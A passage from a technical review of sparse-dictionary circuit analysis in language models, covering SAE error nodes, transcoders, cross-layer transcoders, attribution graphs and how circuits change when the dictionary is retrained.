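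The first row is the most important for circuits. Widening a dictionary moves some of the error into latents, which people may be able to read, but leaves a remainder that hardly shrinks. This fits the formula from Gao and colleagues, in which part of the error doesn't depend on width. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a token with a large error node will probably still have one in a larger dictionary. The nonlinear part of the error fell as L0 rose, but a higher L0 means the circuit has to account for more active latents. The nonlinear part also fell somewhat with width in layers nearer the start and end of the models, though the team had few dictionaries to compare there.

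Nobody knows what the nonlinear part is. Engels and colleagues argue that it contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part, since new dictionaries fit it less well. The gap between 54 and 59% is modest and comes from one dictionary. A poor encoder isn't the main cause, because choosing the codes with an iterative solver reduced the total error by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. However, the solver used the same decoder directions, so directions that training had mixed, for instance through hedging, could still contribute.

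Both parts harm predictions, so neither is just noise that has no effect on later layers. Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether SAE errors are especially harmful. Gurnee found that they damaged a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found no such difference when they compared the errors with changes pointing from one real activation towards another, instead of in a random direction.

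A circuit that traced an error node's inputs would still leave most of the node's content unexplained. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the dictionaries for the components that feed into the residual stream each predicted at most about 10% of the total error.

### A failed attempt on GPT-2

Agreement tasks suit the method because researchers know in advance which property matters and can build pairs of sentences around it. A small team tried the method on ordinary text, using GPT-2 Small and five single prompts. For each prompt, they took the latent in the final layers that most affected the prediction and judged it by the tokens it promoted.

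| Prompt | Model's top next token | Tokens promoted by the strongest final latent |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | Closing parenthesis (82%) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
| "Make America Great" | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
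| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" (9%) | Computer code |

The team counted only the first and fourth latents as matching the prediction, and the graph did not explain why either was active. The strongest inputs to the latent for parentheses were two latents with unclear meanings and one for casual exclamations, and the same was true of the latent for "question". The team argued that if the last step of a circuit doesn't make sense, the earlier steps can't explain the output either. They concluded that SAEs trained separately at each point in the model do not combine into explanations, and suggested dictionaries that span several layers, such as cross-layer transcoders.

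Five prompts on one small model are weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. Each prompt was also judged by a single latent, although several latents may contribute to the same prediction. The criterion was strict, since a latent for the surnames of people called Michael is a reasonable part of a path to "Jordan". The lack of contrasting pairs may also have affected the result. Without a second text to cancel out what the two share, the method counts each active latent's whole contribution, including general support for grammatical English. But circuits are ultimately meant to explain ordinary predictions, and the failure to explain the inputs of even the sensible latents is a real weakness.

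The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which Marks and colleagues edited a classifier's circuit. They trained the classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, the same biased setup as in the spurious correlation test. They traced its circuit on Pythia-70M, read the 67 latents in it, and deleted the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, where 50% is chance. Retraining the last layer on the same biased biographies raised accuracy to 93%, as good as training on balanced data. Deleting the same number of random latents had no effect.

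On Gemma-2-2B, deletion alone raised accuracy only from 68 to 76%, though retraining brought it to 95%. A simpler method, which classified each text by its similarity to 20 hand-picked keywords, reached 90% there without SAEs. The experiment also needed less from the circuit than the GPT-2 attempt did, because people had to recognise what each latent responded to but did not have to follow the edges.

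Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, had more success with edges between latents on GPT-2 Small. In one circuit, a latent is active inside square brackets. A latent for the opening bracket activates it, mostly through a single attention head, and a latent for the closing bracket suppresses it through the same head. The team also traced how the model repeats the "M" of "WebM" when "Web" appears a second time. These circuits involve short, regular patterns, and earlier work on attention heads had already described some of the mechanisms. They show that such edges can be informative on GPT-2, but they don't show that the edges are usually informative on ordinary text.

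### More exact and faster methods

Ge and colleagues avoided approximate slopes by replacing each MLP with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts the MLP's output from its input, and holding the attention pattern fixed. Every edge between active latents is then exactly linear, and the contributions of the graph's starting nodes add up to the value of the output node. These results are exact for the modified model but not for the original. Ge and colleagues also removed all error nodes because the team could not interpret them.

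Ge and colleagues' second change is to remove weak nodes during scoring, working backwards from the output. The usual method scores every node first, so a node can stay in the circuit because of a path through a node that is later removed. In the three-node example with a threshold of 3, the usual method keeps $u$ with a score of 4.2, although 2.4 of that passes through the deleted $v$. Ge and colleagues would remove $v$ first, which would lower $u$'s score to 1.8, so $u$ would be removed too. On 20 prompts in which the model must name the person who receives something, circuits found this way recovered more of the model's output at every size tested.

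*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* chooses all the latents together by training an on-off mask over them so that the circuit's output matches the model's. It places SAEs at only four points in the residual stream and leaves out error nodes. On every task tested, this method needed fewer latents than integrated gradients to reach the same faithfulness, and one circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents. A mask trained to reproduce the output could select latents that the full model doesn't rely on, so the team checked that ablating the selected latents also harmed the full model.

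One of these circuits also led to a correct prediction about new text. The task was to predict what Python prints when a program looks up a name in a table of ages. If the name isn't there, Python prints an error message. The circuit relied on latents that detect repeated tokens, whether or not the repeated word is one of the table's keys. The team therefore built a table in which the name appeared as an entry but not as a key. Gemma gave only an 8% probability to the start of the error message and 66% to a number. Because of the sparse placement, the circuit identifies which information the model needs at four points, but not how the layers between them compute it. Information that passes through unchanged, such as a person's name, needs a latent at every point.

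The fastest recent approach uses no interventions at all. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, record the latents' values on many texts and predict the later latents from the earlier ones with a sparse linear regression:

$$\hat A_{ij}=\arg\min_{A}\ \|Z_j-A^{\top}Z_i\|_F^2+\lambda\|A\|_1 .$$

Each column of $Z_i$ holds one observation's values at an earlier place in the model, and each column of $Z_j$ holds its values at a later place. Each non-zero entry of $\hat A_{ij}$ becomes an edge. The method, CircuitLasso, needs one forward pass per text to record the activations and no backward passes. On 16 small networks with known circuits and one real task, its circuits were about as accurate as those from a leading method based on integrated gradients, and took much less time to find. That benchmark tests circuits of ordinary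 model components. For SAE latents, the evidence is a case study and a classification task on which CircuitLasso matched the accuracy of a method that needs more computation.

Recorded values aren't always enough to distinguish between causal paths. In the three-node example, $v$ is always half of $u$, so $d=0.3u+0.8v$ and $d=0.7u$ fit the data equally well. The penalty favours the second because its coefficients are smaller overall, so the graph omits the edge from $v$, which carries more than half of the effect. Yin and colleagues present their graphs as maps of the strongest dependencies, not as measurements of causal effects, and they have not yet compared the method with learned masks. The regression also leaves reconstruction errors out of the graph, so if one latent affects another through an error node, the graph may show a direct edge between them or no edge.

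## Do transcoders and cross-layer transcoders give clearer circuits?

To trace a circuit through SAEs, researchers must estimate how a latent before an MLP affects a latent after it, and this effect varies from text to text because of the MLP's neurons. Ge and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing each MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input. Connections between transcoder latents are easier to compute and read. However, these connections describe the transcoder, and the model's own MLP may produce the same output in a different way.

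### Why an MLP makes every connection depend on the text

Write the MLP as $W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\phi(W_{\mathrm{in}}x)$. Let latent $i$ belong to an SAE on its input, with decoder direction $d_i$, and let latent $j$ belong to an SAE on its output, with encoder direction $w_j$. The slope of $j$'s pre-activation $\pi_j$ with respect to $i$'s value $z_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \pi_j}{\partial z_i}=w_j^{\top}W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(W_{\mathrm{in}}x)\big)\,W_{\mathrm{in}}\,d_i .$$

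If the neurons are ReLUs, the diagonal matrix has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and which neurons are on depends on the whole activation $x$. Suppose latent $i$ excites two neurons equally, and one of them promotes $j$ as strongly as the other suppresses it. The slope is positive on texts where only the promoting neuron is on, negative where only the suppressing neuron is on, and zero where both are on.

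*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the limits of studying circuits through interventions. An intervention on one text might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but not whether Polish surnames always do this or whether English surnames do it too. Averaging over many texts gives a general answer but no longer explains what the model does on any single text.

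### How a transcoder separates the text from the weights

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \mathcal L=\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-(W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}})\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so once transcoders replace the MLPs, the input to a later transcoder is a sum that contains the term $z_i d_i$ for every earlier latent $i$. Latent $j$ of the later transcoder takes the inner product of this sum with its encoder direction:

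$$\pi_j=\sum_i z_i\,\langle d_i,w_j\rangle+\text{terms from the token embeddings, attention and biases}.$$

The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is therefore $z_i\langle d_i,w_j\rangle$. The value $z_i$ depends on the text, but the inner product, often called a virtual weight, is fixed and can be calculated without running the model.

For example, let $w_j=(1,\,0.5,\,-2)$, and let two earlier latents have decoder directions $d_i=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $d_k=(0,\,0,\,1)$. The virtual weight to $j$ is $0.6+0.4=1$ from $i$ and $-2$ from $k$. On a text where $z_i=3$ and $z_k=1$, latent $i$ contributes 3 and latent $k$ contributes $-2$, so $j$ has a value of 1. On a text where $z_i=z_k=1$, the total is $-1$ and $j$ is inactive.

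The example also shows that a contribution differs from the effect of an ablation. Setting $z_i$ to zero on the first text lowers $j$ from 1 to 0, although $i$ contributed 3. The factorisation gives the terms that sum to a latent's pre-activation, so it explains $j$'s value only where $j$ is active. It also holds constant, for a given text, the scale by which the model normalises the residual stream before each MLP and the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws from each earlier one.

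Connections between tokens also factorise when the attention pattern is held fixed. Suppose an attention head processing token $t$ gives earlier token $s$ the weight $\alpha_{ts}$ and applies the matrix $W_{OV}$ to what it copies. Latent $i$ at $s$ then contributes $\alpha_{ts}\,z_i\,\langle W_{OV}d_i,w_j\rangle$ to latent $j$ at $t$.

To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one latent, keep the earlier latents that contribute most to it, and repeat this for each of those. They can also interpret some latents without looking at any text. For one early GPT-2 latent, they took the inner product of its encoder direction with every token's embedding. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent detects mostly Polish surnames.

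### Are transcoders as good as SAEs?

A circuit that is easy to compute is of little use if its latents are hard to interpret or its reconstructions are poor. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on both measures. They judged 50 random latents from each kind of dictionary without knowing which kind each came from, and found 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable. On GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs at a given L0. But Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same value for SAEs, a confound that Shi and colleagues also point out.

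Lieberum and colleagues got the opposite result on predictions when they trained both kinds of dictionary for Gemma Scope. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs trained on the MLP output did at the same L0. SAEs have the easier task because they receive the vector they must reproduce, whereas a transcoder has to compute it.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) report evidence for both sides. They trained TopK sparse autoencoders, transcoders and skip transcoders, the last of which add a linear term $W_{\mathrm{skip}}x$ to the output. The table gives automated interpretability scores, where chance is 50%.

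| Model and $k$ | Score | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | Interpretability | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| | Increase in model's loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | Interpretability | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| | Increase in model's loss | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | Interpretability | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |
| | Increase in model's loss | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

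Plain transcoders were easier to interpret than SAEs but harmed predictions more, as in Gemma Scope. With a skip term, they harmed predictions less than SAEs. The skip term is linear, so it preserves the factorisation, but whatever passes through it has no latents to label. Transcoders absorbed features about as often as SAEs, which makes sense because they have the same sparsity objective. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuits.

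A test with known answers favours transcoders more clearly. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories with only 8 of 8,192 neurons active in each MLP. Most of its neurons appear to have a single meaning, so a good dictionary should recover them. With identical settings, a transcoder's decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true neurons' output directions, compared with 0.47 for an SAE. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 1%, compared with 3.8% for the SAE.

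This case favours the transcoder because the MLP it imitates, unlike an ordinary MLP, has the same form, width and sparsity as the transcoder. Even so, the transcoder missed the true directions by a wide margin while reproducing 99% of the MLP's output.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Circuits built with a separate transcoder at each layer tend to contain chains of latents with nearly the same meaning, because many models amplify a property over several layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a path of seven latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next, in an 18-layer research model. If one layer's transcoder has no latent for that property, the chain breaks and the researcher can't trace it further back.

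A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) tries to learn such a property once. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$z^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to \ell}z^{k}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. All layers train together on

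$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\big(c\,\|D_i^{\ell}\|\,z_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $D_i^\ell$ joins all of a latent's decoder vectors end to end. The tanh levels off for strong activations, so the penalty is closer to a count of active latents than L1 is.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on the research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% and an L0 of 88, compared with 21.7% and 235 for Haiku. When the CLT's output replaced every MLP in the research model, this replacement model gave the same top next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with over 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure. The replacement model is still too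 inaccurate to stand in for the original directly.

### Attribution graphs

To explain a particular prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists its ingredients: the CLT's latents, the original model's attention patterns and normalisation scales on that prompt, and a correction at each layer for whatever the CLT got wrong. An attribution graph shows how the parts of this local model combine. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

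$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}\big\langle J^{\ell}d_s^{\ell},\,w_t\big\rangle ,$$

where $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ and $J^\ell$ is the linear map that carries it through the frozen attention heads and residual stream to $t$. The incoming edges of a latent add up to its pre-activation, apart from constants. One backward pass per target node gives all of them.

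A full graph can have millions of edges, so the team keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar latents by hand into "supernodes".

On the prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph has parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and another determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The team tested this by reversing the sign of the latents for the final 6. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. The prediction was not always exact. Reversing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, while 6 plus 6 would suggest 92.

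Most graphs are harder to read than this one. The companion paper on Haiku reports that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from those successes.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and dividing by the total entering the target node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with entry $A_{ts}$ for the edge from $s$ to $t$, then

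$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

gives the combined strength of all paths between any two nodes. Nothing feeds into an error node, so every path traced back from the output ends either at an error or at a token of the prompt. The replacement score is the share that ends at tokens:

$$R=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}}B_{\text{out},e}.$$

The completeness score asks, for each node, what share of its immediate inputs comes from something other than errors, and averages the answers:

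$$C=\frac{\sum_n b_n(1-\varepsilon_n)}{\sum_n b_n}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the share of node $n$'s inputs that come from errors, $b_n$ is the node's influence on the output, and the sum covers the output (with $b=1$) and all latents.

Suppose the output receives 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error, and that latent receives half its input from tokens and half from an error. The replacement score is $0.8\times0.5=0.4$. The completeness score is $(0.8+0.8\times0.5)/1.8$, or 0.67. Completeness is higher because it includes the latent's full contribution to the output, while replacement includes only the half that traces back to tokens.

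Ameisen and colleagues give these values for example graphs from dictionaries of 10 million latents:

| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score (predicting "telephone") | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Completeness score (same prompt) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average path length (analogy between capitals) | 3.7 | 2.3 |

These are single prompts, but CLTs also scored better on average across the team's evaluation prompts, and using them improved scores more than any other change to the method. Shorter paths may account for much of the higher replacement score. If errors supply a fifth of every node's input, 64% of the influence is free of errors after two steps and 41% after four. A CLT can therefore raise the replacement score by shortening paths, without explaining individual nodes any better. The nearly equal completeness scores suggest that this happened on the "telephone"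 prompt.

The CLT also had far more parameters at the same number of latents, because each latent needs a decoder vector for every later layer. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some measures and comparable on others. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* found even less difference in an image model, where CLTs matched or slightly beat per-layer transcoders at preserving classifications.

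CLTs are hard to train, which has limited their use outside Anthropic. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, software that computes attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters with either kind of transcoder. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) added training tools with *CLT-Forge*. They trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs. These scores are higher than those in the table, but they don't show that the dictionaries are better, because the models and prompts differ. Training directly for a high replacement score gave unstable results, so reconstruction error is still the usual training target.

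### What the exact match leaves out

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly on the prompt it was built for, because error nodes make up any difference, as they do in SAE circuits. The match is therefore not evidence that the CLT is accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

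The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why the model attends where it does. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because attention finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that an earlier "Sally" leads to "Sally". When Haiku picks the year the Second World War ended from a list, the graph traces answer "B" to the letter B and omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Earlier methods that studied attention heads could explain the "Aunt Sally" case, so the newer method does worse on it.

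One can extend the factorisation to attention. Before normalisation, the score that a head gives token $s$ when processing token $t$ is a product of the two residual streams, $x_t^{\top}W_{QK}x_s$. Writing each stream as a sum of latents turns the main part of the score into

$$\sum_{i,j}z_i(t)\,z_j(s)\;d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_j ,$$

which credits pairs of latents, such as one for "the current word is Aunt" and one for "the previous word was Aunt". With a hundred active latents at each token, every head has 10,000 pairs to consider for every pair of tokens. In July 2025, Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, published a method that explains attention patterns through such interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. Hanna and colleagues note that this kind of work brings SAEs on attention outputs or the residual stream back into the circuit.

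### Interference between weights

Virtual weights don't depend on the text, so a researcher could in principle use them to learn how the model's latents connect in general, not just on a single prompt. Superposition makes this difficult, because overlapping directions give unrelated latents non-zero virtual weights too. Among a million random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, the one closest to a given encoder direction will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it by chance.

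Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) demonstrated the problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using a small network that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They trained the network from two seeds and compared the virtual weights. The weights needed for the task were clearly positive in both networks, while the rest varied independently between seeds. In a more complex network, useful and accidental weights overlapped in size, so a size cut-off could not separate them.

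Large models show signs of the same thing. In Anthropic's research model, many of the very largest positive virtual weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, connect latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues therefore reweight each connection by how often its two ends are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}}=\frac{\mathbb E[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb E[z_j]}\,\langle d_i,w_j\rangle .$$

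This brings out more connections that make sense, but it makes the ranking depend heavily on the sample of text. It also hides inhibition, because a latent is never active at the same time as one it always suppresses.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) keep only connections that are much stronger than the rest, then check that the latent activates on the tokens those connections point to. For latents that respond to particular tokens, the resulting descriptions are at least as good as those language models write from examples. Many other latents depend on context, and for those a strong virtual weight did not always correspond to a connection on real text.

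*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measures the effect of individual weights on a trained one-layer transformer's loss. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection only makes predictions worse. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by just 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But expanding the model into virtual weights had turned its 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights, and the helpful ones alone outnumbered the original parameters, so this description is larger than the model even without interference.

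Attribution graphs avoid much of the problem because they show only latents that are active on the prompt. But "IN" does push the model towards "utions" whenever it occurs, so a graph would correctly include that edge even though it serves no purpose.

### The same output by a different mechanism

An SAE only has to describe an activation, but a transcoder also has to compute one, and there may be several ways to do so. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple case in which training picks the wrong one. The original network takes the absolute value of every coordinate separately, using two neurons for each:

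$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On varied sparse inputs, a transcoder recovers these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,\dots,0)$, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a latent that detects $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$, although the original network has no special mechanism for $p$. The ordinary latents for the first three coordinates shifted so that they were inactive on $p$. One active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three, so training favours this change, much as it favours absorption in SAEs.

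The difference appears when the input changes slightly. A latent such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ is 1 at $p$ and 0 if any of the three coordinates is missing. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 changes the first three outputs of the original network to $(1.1, 1, 1)$, but the transcoder's to $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1)$. A graph built from this transcoder would wrongly show that all three inputs influence each output.

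This suggests training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs, as well as its outputs. Comparing full matrices is expensive, but the squared difference is proportional to an average over random vectors $v$,

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2\;\propto\;\mathbb E_v\,\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v-J_{\mathrm{TC}}v\|_2^2 ,$$

which is cheap to estimate. In the toy model, this removed the false latent. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where some of the MLP's slopes are themselves a by-product of superposition.

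CLTs can also go wrong by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this with a hand-built network that computes "($a$ XOR $b$) AND ($c$ XOR $d$)". The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. According to an earlier post on the same work, a CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a latent in the second layer. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table from inputs to final answers. Per-layer transcoders, which cannot write to later layers, learned the second step.

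The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the length of a latent's joined decoder vectors. If one latent writes a vector of length one to each of $N$ layers, the total length is $\sqrt N$, while $N$ separate latents would have a combined length of $N$. Writing to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another latent. Using one latent also lowers the penalty when a property really does persist through the layers, which was the reason for using CLTs, so the objective does not distinguish between the two situations.

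CLTs trained on language models show signs of skipping. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in each layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the CLT's contributions to the output came from the first two layers.

The two methods can also give conflicting explanations. When Gemma completes a phrase of the MIT software licence with "sell", the per-layer graph includes latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that general grammar contributes to the memorised text. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 without them. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The CLT's graph has no equivalent latents and looks like pure memorisation. The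 interventions support the per-layer explanation, but this is only one phrase, and nobody knows the model's true circuit.

Anthropic used interventions to test how far CLT graphs can be trusted on real prompts. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating it. This includes indirect effects, which are the informative ones because an intervention with attention frozen is almost bound to confirm a direct edge. When the team perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and agreement fell steadily after that. Larger CLTs did slightly worse, although they reconstructed better. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs on this test, so skipping steps gave CLTs shorter graphs without making them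 clearly worse overall or more faithful.

The most direct remedy for skipping would be to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that one latent writing to $N$ layers incurs the same penalty as $N$ latents. The XOR experiment did not test this. A reader who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training but could still hide any step within that range.

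## What changes in a circuit when the dictionary under it changes?

A new dictionary gives a circuit new nodes even when the model stays the same. Few studies have directly tested whether the circuit still explains the model's behaviour in the same way, and none appears to have traced the circuit for one task repeatedly while changing only the dictionary's width, L0 or random seed. The closest work compares graphs between two neighbouring layers, or tests how well researchers can use different dictionaries to control a circuit they already understand. Researchers still have to infer how most dictionary defects affect a circuit.

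### Retraining the dictionaries

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained TopK dictionaries on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M eight times, each with 16,384 latents and $k=32$. Six runs had different seeds. The other two had the same starting weights but saw the data in different orders. For a given text, the graph between the two layers is the matrix

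$$W = E\,J\,D ,$$

where $D$ holds the decoder directions at layer 3, $E$ holds the encoder directions at layer 4, and $J$ holds the slopes of the model's own computation between them. $J$ depends only on the model and the text, so any difference between two runs' graphs comes from the dictionaries.

To compare runs A and B, Li wrote each direction in A as a non-negative combination of a few directions in B, so that $D_A\approx D_BM$ and $E_A\approx N E_B$. Substituting these gives $W_A\approx N W_B M$, which reconstructs A's graph from B's. The score is 1 if the reconstruction is exact and 0 if it is no better than an empty graph.

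| Part of A's graph | What B supplies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | At most one latent for each of A's | 0.22 |
| All latents | Combinations of latents | 0.57 |
| Active latents | Combinations of any latents | 0.85 |
| Active latents | Combinations of active latents only | 0.47 |

The score of 0.85 shows that two runs capture much the same connections but divide them among latents differently. A single direction from the other run could fit only 20% of decoder directions. However, a researcher who traces a graph sees only the active latents, and the score fell to 0.47 when only those were counted. Most of the loss involved latents just below the TopK cutoff. Restoring the tenth of B's inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. Changing only the data order led to almost as large a drop as changing the seed.

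These results come from one width, one value of $k$ and two layers of a small model. They also cover all connections equally, but a task circuit keeps only the strongest nodes, which may be more repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents recurring across seeds carry most of the information relevant to predictions, but nobody has checked whether the circuits built from them also recur.

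The evidence on dictionary width is even weaker, because most studies compare latents instead of circuits. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found that in the early layers of transformers trained on molecules, over 80% of a small dictionary's latents had a counterpart in a larger one with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In other layers, 55 to 65% did. Even a perfect match would not show whether the larger dictionary's extra latents change the paths between the matched ones.

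### Training method and the accuracy of a graph

The cutoff also affects how well a graph predicts the effects of interventions. Li set single latents at layer 3 to zero, using a public pair of TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, and the set of active latents at layer 4 changed in 84% of cases. A standard graph keeps this set fixed. Its median error in predicting the new latent values was 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

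ReLU dictionaries have no such jumps, because a latent's value rises smoothly from zero. On another version of Pythia-70M, the standard graph's error was 0.794 with public TopK dictionaries and 0.075 with public ReLU dictionaries at the same layers. The ReLU dictionaries gave the more accurate graph even though their reconstruction was worse, leaving 17% and 22% of the variance unexplained at the two layers, compared with 13% and 16% for the TopK dictionaries. Different groups released the two sets and trained them differently, so the comparison is not controlled, but it is direct evidence that reconstruction can be a poor criterion for choosing a dictionary for circuits.

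Li removed most of the error by adding the predicted change to every latent's score and applying the TopK rule again, which reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. Surprisingly, the better predictions of latents gave worse predictions of the model's output. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement by writing the predicted latents back into the model while holding the reconstruction error fixed. The corrected graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

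When one latent switches off and another switches on, the decoder removes one sizeable vector and adds another. On the public TopK pairs, the part of the change due to such switches was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the activation. The reconstruction error changed at the same time and cancelled the excess. So during an intervention, an error node can compensate for changes in which latents are active, in addition to holding what the dictionary missed on the original text.

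### Two circuits with known answers

Makelov and colleagues varied the dictionary on a task whose circuit Wang and colleagues had already worked out. GPT-2 Small should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In Wang and colleagues' account, some attention heads detect the repeated name and its position, and later heads use this information to copy the other name.

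Three properties describe each sentence: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from these labels. The vector for a value $v$ of a property is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_v = \mathbb E[h\mid \text{property}=v]-\mathbb E[h].$$

An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three such vectors. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's. In at least 80% of cases, such an edit produced the same prediction as inserting the actual activation from a sentence with the new value.

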